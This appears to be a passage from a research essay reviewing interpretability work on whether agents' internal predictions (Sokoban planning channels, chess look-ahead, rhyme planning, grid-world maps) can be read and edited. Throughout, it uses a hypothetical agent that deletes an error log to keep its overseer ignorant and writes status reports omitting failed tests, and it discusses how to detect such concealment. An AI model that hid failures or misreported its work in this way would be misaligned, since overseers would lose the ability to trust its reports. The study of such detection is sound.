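The theorem doesn't show where the world model is stored or whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover accurate probabilities by offering the table bets, even though it contains only actions and never computes a prediction. For much the same reason, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, an essay on when systems that behave like agents are also built like them, gives no credit to theorems that establish only equivalent behaviour.

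A neural network is too small to be such a table, so it must compress what it has learned. The paper argues that a capable agent's activations must therefore encode the model, because the policy is a function of them. But recovering the model takes many queries with different goals, and in any one run the network receives one goal and one history and produces one action. The theorem therefore does not imply that the activations before the deletion contain the prediction that the overseer will stay ignorant.

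Editing activations may not fill this gap. Richens and colleagues warn that such evidence can be circular. Researchers often infer that a network has a world model because its behaviour changes sensibly when they edit its representation of the world. But assuming that an agent responds competently to such edits comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The warning seems most serious for negative results. If the agent's action stays the same after an edit, the agent may have no prediction, or it may have one and respond badly to the edit. If the action changes to fit the edited prediction, the experimenter has observed the response and need not assume it.

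### Habits and negative results

An agent may have a good world model and still act from habit in a familiar situation. Suppose its training included thousands of clean-up tasks, and the graders gave lower scores when they found errors in the logs. The agent might learn to delete any log that contains the word "error". Training would have favoured this rule because it hid errors from the graders, but the agent could apply it without predicting what anyone will see. Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would act differently if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. Deleting logs out of habit does not meet that description, even if the rest of the agent's behaviour does.

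If the agent still deletes the log after the edit, it may have foreseen the concealment without caring about it, it may have made no prediction, or the edit may have failed to change the prediction. To test whether the edit worked, the experimenter can ask the agent whether the overseer will learn of the failure, or check whether the agent now words its status report differently. If these responses change but the agent still deletes the log, a failed edit is less likely, because the edit reached a prediction that the agent uses for something.

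The next step is to remove the expected gain in space, which should stop an agent that only wanted the space. An agent that deletes out of habit would carry on without the expected gain, the expected concealment or both. So would an agent with an untested reason, but the experimenter can look for the habit's trigger by substituting a log of the same size that contains no errors. If the agent deletes only logs with errors, and editing its predictions makes no difference, habit is the most likely explanation.

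A negative result of this kind would mean that hiding the failure was not the agent's reason for deleting the log. The agent would still be unsafe, because training would have produced a system that hides failures whenever the trigger appears. But the remedy might be simpler. If the server refused to delete the log, an agent acting from habit would have no reason to look for another way to hide the failure, unlike an agent that wanted to hide it.

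In the two-hundred-step task, the actions at steps 12, 60 and 140 that together hid the failure might also be separate habits that each earned good scores in training. This is less plausible if the agent keeps the overseer ignorant on many unfamiliar servers, by different means on each. The theorems suggest that an agent that succeeds this flexibly must have learned a good deal about what its actions do, but we still wouldn't know whether it used that knowledge at step 12.

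### What an explicit prediction looks like

Some systems predict the results of actions explicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes language models that take the history of a task and an agent's latest action and predict what the environment will return. The team trained these models on more than ten million recorded trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including terminals and phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts an out-of-memory error message. In another, an agent taps "Buy Now" and the model produces the checkout screen. Since the action is an input, an experimenter could enter a deletion in one run and a compression in another, then compare the predictions.

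In these examples the predictor is separate from the agent, so its predictions are weak evidence of why the agent acted. The team also had a smaller model practice predicting observations and then carry out tasks itself. Its written reasoning sometimes included a prediction of what the environment would return, and the accuracy of these predictions rose from 69.9% before the practice to 78.3% after.

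In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the practice, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so a routing rule should be enough. It tried one routing change after another until it ran out of time. After the practice, it predicted that the server would check the recipient first and reject the message before choosing a route, so it added the address to the list of known recipients.

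The later prediction has the right form for the test because it is about what will happen if the model changes only the routing. It also appears to explain the model's next action. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares a model before and after training, and training may have changed much more than this one belief. A consequence-intervention test would swap the two predictions within a single model and check whether its next command changed.

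An agent can also be good at predicting observations without predicting every consequence that matters. When it deletes the log, the terminal usually prints nothing, and a later check of the disk shows six more free gigabytes. The agent never observes what the overseer knows the next morning. Training on observations therefore rewards the agent for accurately predicting the freed space, but rewards it for predictions about the overseer only if the overseer's reaction reaches it before the task ends.

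## A puzzle-playing network whose predictions can be found and edited

The clearest success in finding and editing an agent's predictions comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In the game, a character moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can push a box but not pull it, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. A good player has to work out where the boxes will go before moving them.

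The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. It received a small penalty for each move, a reward for each box on a target, and a much larger reward for finishing the level. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

The network has three layers, each with a memory that carries over from one move to the next. Each memory has the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, so it can revise its memory.

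### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep two predictions for each square:

- the direction from which the character will next enter it;
- the direction in which the character will next push a box off it.

Each prediction can be up, down, left, right or never. To get the correct labels, the researchers let the network play 3,000 levels and recorded what it went on to do. They then trained probes to predict the label for a square from the 32 numbers the network stores for that square.

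The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe. It averages the scores for the five possible answers, so a probe cannot do well by always predicting "never", the correct answer for most squares. For box pushes, the second-layer probes scored 0.93 when they read one square and 0.95 when they read a three-by-three patch. For comparison, probes trained on the board itself instead of the network's memory scored 0.25 with one square and 0.52 with nine. For the character's own path, the third-layer probes scored 0.85 with one square and 0.90 with nine. Since reading the neighboring squares improved the scores only slightly, the network seems to store each prediction mostly at the matching square.

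Bush and colleagues also tested a different idea, that the network stores a list of future moves. If it did, a probe should be able to read those moves from the network's memory. They trained much larger probes on a layer's whole memory to predict the move one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. Researchers who had tested only this idea might have concluded that the network had no plan.

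### Watching the plan form

When the predictions are decoded for the whole board at once, they form paths that connect boxes to targets. The paths grow over successive passes, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Some early paths would fail. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the character off from another box. Within a few passes, the plan changed to a longer route around the corridor.

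The plans also improve with extra computation. When the researchers made the character stand still for the first five moves of a level, giving the network 15 more passes, the decoded plans became steadily better at predicting what the network later did, and its play improved. In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels with no idle moves when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three when it was fourteen squares long. This is what one would expect if the plan has to grow backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

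### Editing the plan

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the character could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate movement to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with directions from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

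| Edited layer | Longer walk, trained probes | Longer walk, random probes | Longer push, trained probes | Longer push, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| **Second** | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| **Third** | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The walking results look best, but the random edits also diverted the character quite often. Their success varied widely between random probes, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the third layer. Some arbitrary disturbances on the short path may be enough to make the character avoid it. The third-layer result for pushing is arguably stronger evidence, because random edits almost never produced the longer push, but the first-layer result for pushing is much less convincing.

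Edits could make this network play better, which matters because damage alone might also make it take a worse route. Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels with a corridor that the obvious first push would block. The network solved none of them unaided. The researchers then edited its memory to indicate that the character would later step into the corridor entrance. This changed the first push, and the network began to solve levels it had failed.

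### Why the edits worked

The world was small, and the researchers knew all its rules. The network received the whole board as input, and no move had a random result. The researchers could therefore label every square correctly, build levels with exactly two routes, and specify in advance what a successful edit should do.

Bush and colleagues could also guess which concepts to look for, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours. The same approach gave much less clear results in Mini PacMan, a game in which the character eats food and avoids ghosts. A network of the same design showed little sign of storing the direction from which the character would next enter each square. When they limited the prediction to the next 16 moves, probes could extract some information, but it was unclear what the network had stored. Each square's activations may have stored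 only whether the character would pass through, or the network may have stored directions too, spread over neighbouring squares. The researchers suspect that the concepts they looked for were only correlated with the ones the network used.

Each Sokoban prediction also had a known location in the network, a set of 32 numbers at the matching square. The best layer for reading a prediction sometimes differed from the best layer for editing it. In a nine-layer version of the network, probes read the box routes more accurately in the eighth layer than in the sixth, but edits to those routes worked much better in the sixth.

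Finally, the researchers kept reapplying the edits, because the network revises its plan before every move and a single edit might not have lasted. They added "never" to the short route at every move, and repeated the edit to the long route until the character had entered that route's first square or pushed the box off it. Repeating the edits was easy because the squares stayed in the same place. Language-model agents rarely meet any of these conditions, since their predictions don't correspond to squares on a board.

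### A plan is not yet a reason

These experiments show that the network's plans guide what it does, but not which outcome it acted for. Ward and colleagues' definition depends on guaranteeing an outcome under another action, and the edits did not guarantee any outcome. They made the network compute as if the character would not use the short route. Similarly, a driver who becomes convinced that she won't take the motorway will take the back road whether she is going to work or to the dentist, so her change of route doesn't show where she is going.

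The character's path is a forecast of the network's own actions, and the box's path is a forecast of their effect on the world. In Sokoban the action and the effect cannot be separated, because the character moves a box by stepping into it. The edited variable is therefore both the plan and the predicted effect. It represents what will happen, with no separate value for what would happen if the character did something else.

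The experiments with an added wall come a little closer. When the wall blocked a planned route, the network formed another route to the target, as we would expect if it had planned the first one to get the box there. But the wall also made the original pushes impossible, so it changed both the available actions and their result.

A better test would edit a prediction about a target. If the network plans to push a box to the left-hand target, the experimenter could edit its plan for a second box so that the network computes as if that box will fill the target anyway. If the first box then goes elsewhere, its route depended on filling that target. Bush and colleagues saw something like this without an edit in several levels, where the early plan sent two boxes to the same target and later passes redirected one of them. Even a successful edit would not show whether the network fills a target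 for its own sake or as a means to finishing the level, since training rewarded both.

### The circuit behind the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another Sokoban network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and each number belongs to a channel that covers the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carried parts of the plan. In a typical one of these, a high value on a square meant that a box there would move in a particular direction.

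When the researchers erased what the plan channels carried over from one move to the next, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Some of this difference could have come from there being more plan channels to erase, so the researchers also tried random sets of 37 plan channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

The network has short-term channels, which represent roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, which represent moves about ten to fifty steps away. It needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel represents the later push until the first push has happened, and then a short-term channel represents it.

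Editing these channels also worked better than editing along probe directions. Over 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the network's next action. They succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with a probe of box movement. For the character's own movement, the success rates were 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with a probe. They conclude that the probes had relied partly on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not affect the action.

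They could also explain how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The network appears to favour whichever route connects to the target first, rather than choosing routes to save moves. Short routes usually connect first, which would explain why it usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer one needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Training penalised every move, and that pressure shaped the network's behaviour, but an experimenter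 looking for a prediction that one route is shorter would find nothing to edit.

The values in these channels also partly measure how good a move is, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. A single number can therefore combine the plan, the expected effect and something like a preference, so editing it changes all three. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four more networks they trained separately. They still cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

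### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder case because the opponent also affects what happens. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through many possible games, but this network takes one position as input and produces its answer in a single pass. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Like the Sokoban networks, it keeps separate activations for every square.

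The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so simple rules of thumb would probably not be enough to solve them. They looked inside the network for the third move of the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly to alter the best move, then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15%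 when the same method was applied to an untrained network.

Another experiment came closer to separating a plan from its consequences. Some parts of the network pass information between squares along the lines a particular piece can move on. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook parts from carrying information away from the rook's destination. The network could still represent the move, but it could no longer use those parts to compute what the rook would attack from there. The log odds of the network's preferred first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on the consequences of a later move. However, the researchers only removed information about those consequences and did not replace it with a different prediction.

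*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and the seventh seems to be near the network's limit. How much a future move mattered also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. In 609 puzzles chosen to test for alternatives, the network seemed to evaluate more than one line of play, and disrupting the squares used by one line often made it choose the other. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching found no significant direct effect of those replies on the choice of move. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to edit predicted consequences, because an opponent's reply is a clearer example of a consequence than the player's own next move. It may only mean that patching single squares misses an indirect effect.

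A prediction can also influence the network's choice of move without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the same network favoured the correct move in a middle layer but chose a different move in its final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and blocking the look-ahead made the correct move less likely. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning when shown the position after the correct move than when shown the position after the move it chose.

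The late layers seem to override the correct move because they favour safe play. Most of these puzzles call for a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Similarly, in the log example, an agent's prediction that deletion will hide the failure might make deletion more likely, but a learned preference in later layers could still determine the action. Editing the prediction would then leave the action unchanged. It is useful to also measure how much the edit changes the probability of each command, because an experimenter who looked only at the final command would miss the prediction's influence.

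## How far ahead language models plan within a single reply

A language model could choose a word some time before writing it. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for this, because the last word of a line has to both rhyme and make sense. If the model doesn't choose that word until the end of the line, there may be no word that does both.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". By tracing the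 computation, they found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. This explains why the edit changed the phrase leading up to the last word as well as the word itself.

The researchers suppressed both planned words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, and this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

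### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this result into a definition. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation of the word that meets two conditions:

- it causes the model to write the word, at some point after the very next token;
- it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

They call the first forward planning and the second backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

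Decoding a future word satisfies neither condition. If a model is writing the even numbers in order, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though continuing the sequence requires no plan. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, as in the networks that counted objects.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest also wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest never wrote "an" in those cases. The smaller models sometimes worked out the later word but failed to make the earlier word agree with it. In a similar task with "is" and "are",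 models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The researchers found the features involved using transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to reproduce part of each layer's computation with features, few of which are active on any given input. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

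They also checked whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. Edits to these features had much weaker effects when all other features were held fixed, so most of the influence passed through other features that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of planning, but only over a distance of one word.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme for about 60% of first lines. It seemed to write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end, features for an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the features for the rhyming sound.

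The model represented the rhyme sound with several features. To rhyme with "stayed", it used some features for the vowel and others for the final "d", so editing only one group would leave half of the old rhyme in place. The researchers' automatic rule for finding these features also missed a fair number of them. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and those for a new sound by 7. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

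The edit also changed the words before the rhyme, but this alone does not show that those words prepared for it. To check, the researchers took second lines written with and without the edit, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both with the edit still in place. The new rhyme was about equally likely in both cases. There were some smaller-scale exceptions in a minority of couplets, where the largest model had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night".

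In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from tests of 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token near the end of the first line, using the difference between average activations for lines with two different rhyme sounds. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They then removed the first line, the last word of the second line and the edit, and had the model supply a new last word. It chose a word with the new sound about as often as it recovered the original sound from unedited lines, so the words before the rhyme did lead towards it.

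Differences between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the edit in place while the model finished the line, and a model pushed strongly towards a sound might reach it from almost any beginning. Maar and colleagues removed that push, so their test seems more sensitive. They also steered along the whole average difference between two groups of lines, whereas Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features their rule had found. Couplets probably involve more backward planning than the Qwen-3 results suggest, although it may be weak.

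### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line is ambiguous because it may change the model's representation of that word rather than its plan for the next line. If the model processed "fright" as "fear", it would also end the next line differently, to rhyme with "fear". The line break is a better place to steer because it has no sound of its own.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested how well probes at the line break and at the token after it predicted the coming rhyme in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break did clearly better. They point out that the network may simply copy information about the last word to the line break, without any later computation using it.

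They then patched in activations from a run with a different rhyme. For example, they gave the model "She felt a sudden sense of fright" but inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear", and the model finished its second line with "appear". The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
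|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 76% | 1% |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 75% | 2% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 90% | 0% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used what was stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, in the early layers the last word controlled the rhyme. Its influence dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the influence of the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. The 63% estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. They measured only the final rhyme, so their results concern forward planning.

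Five attention heads, which copy information between tokens, carried most of the information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching this route alone produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so testing the heads one at a time would have missed their role.

Maar and colleagues found that the older Gemma2 9B also responds to steering at the line break. Two of its attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, although what they copy affects the output only at certain points. In four couplets, patching these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Experimenters need to edit the activations at the line break only once, because later tokens keep attending to them, whereas the Sokoban researchers had to repeat their edits at every move.

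### Planning in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning differently. It counts a feature as part of a plan if the feature promotes a specific later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. Features that matter only immediately before the later token count as improvisation.

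Unlike Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, this condition does not require the earlier words to fit the planned word, so an edit that merely disrupted the model could pass. To limit this, the researchers excluded cases where the edited output was nonsense or the planned token had already appeared in the prompt.

Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. The model apparently combined the sound and the theme only when it reached the last word, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it in advance.

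Researchers studied 60 short programming tasks that a language model could solve. They identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest as either. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python code refers to as element 1. A feature that promoted this "1" was already active eight tokens before the model wrote it, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding a comma and never specified what to sort by.

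This example is useful because the comma only makes sense if something follows it. But the feature might represent the part of the request that makes the second element important, and suppressing the feature might make the model lose track of what the engineer wanted. The C-4 conversation was ambiguous in a similar way.

Plans can also be wrong. The same model, before it was trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two competing continuations of a formula, and suppressing the features for the incorrect continuation led it to write the correct formula.

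### How far ahead, and what is predicted

Plans within a single reply extend from one word to about a line of verse, which is typically around eight tokens. Planning even eight tokens ahead seems unusual in ordinary text. Ma and Rui's probes predicted tokens at that distance no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

Models do not seem to plan much further ahead when they reason in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models working through 12 kinds of problem. For a model they had trained on those problems, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only up to two tokens ahead. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to 97%.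 On easier questions that mostly required knowledge, probes could roughly predict the answer much earlier, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning.

Language models may predict broader features of their text further ahead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 stories by four models with 24 billion to 32 billion parameters and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story's world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. But their advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far was clear only for the next event, so the more distant predictions may reflect what any careful reader could infer from the text.

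In one model, OLMo, steering towards events that change relationships raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away from them lowered it by 24. In a Gemma model, steering in either direction lowered the share and often produced broken text, even though probes had predicted upcoming events best in that model.

There is less evidence from larger models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method in 2026 that translates activations into readable text. The method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". This suggests that stronger models still plan, but one couplet cannot show whether they plan further ahead.

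Rhymes, articles and list indices are all text that the model itself will write. So are predicted story events and the behaviour that Kortukov and colleagues' probes forecast. In the log example, an agent might represent the log file's name a few tokens before writing it in a command. Editing that representation could make the agent delete a different file, but would not change what it expects the overseer to know afterwards.

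Backward planning has part of the structure that a consequence-intervention test needs, because an earlier choice depends on a later result. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like" partly because it planned to write "rabbit" later, and it stopped writing "like" when researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit". The same experiment on an agent would require a representation of something that happens after the reply ends.

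Planning might also require a representation of what would follow a different action. In small symbolic environments, Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for information about paths that a language model did not choose. The main probe scored 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a predictor given only the text and the model's choice. A later version with tighter controls scored 52.1%, where chance was 50%. Sion cautions that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, and cites earlier work that did find traces of unused but correct continuations.

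### Tracing causes back from a general action

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which token to explain, such as "rabbit" or "an", and could trace back from it to the features that had promoted it. A deletion command could be traced in the same way, but a status report that deceives by leaving out a failed test has no such token to start from.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a general action instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. The experimenter would first use a probe or a difference between average activations to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action. The tracing method would then identify which earlier features pushed the activations along that direction, just as it does for a token. For the status report, the experimenter could find the direction by comparing reports that omit a failure with reports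 that mention one. If features representing the overseer's ignorance contributed strongly to the omission, they would be good candidates for an edit.

The paper describes this as possible but notes that little work has tried it. The direction would have to represent the omission itself rather than an accompanying difference, such as a shorter or more cheerful report. The tracing method also takes the network's attention to earlier tokens as given, so it can miss features that matter because they direct that attention. The features for an approaching line ending work this way, and Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to confirm the features' role. An agent's expectation about the overseer could likewise affect a report by determining which parts of the task history the network attends to, and a trace from the omission might miss that expectation.

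## Language-model agents in small worlds: readable information, weak control

To test whether a language model predicts events in the world, and not only its own text, researchers need a world whose events they can compute. Two studies of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, used small grid worlds. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved up, down, left or right towards a goal. As in Sokoban, moves had no random effects, so the researchers always knew the true state, the effect of every move and the shortest route.

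### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares with varying amounts of wall. The researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the model began reasoning and three just after it finished, then trained probes to predict what each square contained. With the activations from before reasoning, a small neural-network probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe, which uses a single direction per answer, was right for only 39.1% on the same grids. Steering also works along a single direction, so it may be a poor way to edit the model's map of the grid.

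The decoded maps were blurred. The probes often placed the agent or the goal on several neighbouring squares, although their best guesses were on average less than two squares from the true position. The probes also often missed walls.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been optimal on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to aim for the goal. But in an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes will look optimal on a wrong map by chance. The decoded maps explained 88.4% of mistakes in fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes, as we would expect if chance played a part.

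Some mistakes seem to have had another cause. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, these moves resemble a habit, and editing what the model expects the key to do might not change them.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its earlier guesses to work out later moves, and a prediction counted only if every move up to that point was correct. The best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning, compared with 41.5% before. The best result for the next five moves was 7.3%, using activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and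 all five right about 0.1% of the time.

That baseline is easy to beat because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. A decoder that detects only that the goal is far to the right can predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct. If each move were predicted with 41.5% accuracy, independently of the others, the decoder would get five in a row about 1% of the time. Its actual success rate was roughly six times higher, which may reflect straight routes as much as a detailed plan.

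Activations from after reasoning gave better predictions of moves up to four steps ahead than those from before it, but worse predictions from five steps on. The accuracy of the maps also fell, from about 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the network from representing the general layout towards representing the immediate choice.

The agent may still have planned the whole route in its reasoning text, which the network can attend to. The agent also sees the grid again at the next step, so the network doesn't need to store the fifth move while it produces the first. In a long task, an experimenter who examines the activations just before a command might therefore find the command but not what the agent expects to happen several steps later.

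### Measuring the gap between belief and action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* examined whether the model acts on the information that probes can find. It analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 trajectories in a 9×9 grid where the agent had to collect a key and pass a locked door.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with three probes, one each for the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability $\hat{q}(s)$ for each possible state $s$. They inferred the model's values from its choices using inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns each state a value $g(s)$ such that the model tends to choose moves that lead to states with higher values.

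If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the gap between belief and action is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The first term is the expected value of the best available move, given the model's estimated beliefs. The second is the expected value of the move the model made. In an example the researchers constructed, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

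For comparison, the researchers forced the model to choose without reasoning. Reasoning apparently brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, with the average gap falling from 0.467 to 0.268, but did not make its beliefs about the grid more precise. In states that the probes had not seen in training, they decoded the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

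The size of this improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. They correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps are not quite on the same scale. Values that fit the choices better will tend to produce a smaller gap in any case.

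The researchers got more direct evidence by questioning the model. Some questions were about the consequences of a particular move, such as whether it would hit a wall or leave the agent holding the key. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked. But the researchers asked these questions in separate runs, so the answers may rest on computations that the model never performed when it chose its move.

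### When the model settles on a move

To see when the choice formed, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced an answer. Across 1,276 decisions, the probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The researchers define commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changes. The model committed at a median of 49% of the way through the text, after its preferred move had changed six times on average. When the text announced a choice, the forced answers had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

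Commitment in this sense can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it still had a 9% chance of changing its preference again. An experimenter who wants to edit a prediction before the model settles on a move would probably have to act in the first half of the reasoning, without knowing exactly when the model will settle.

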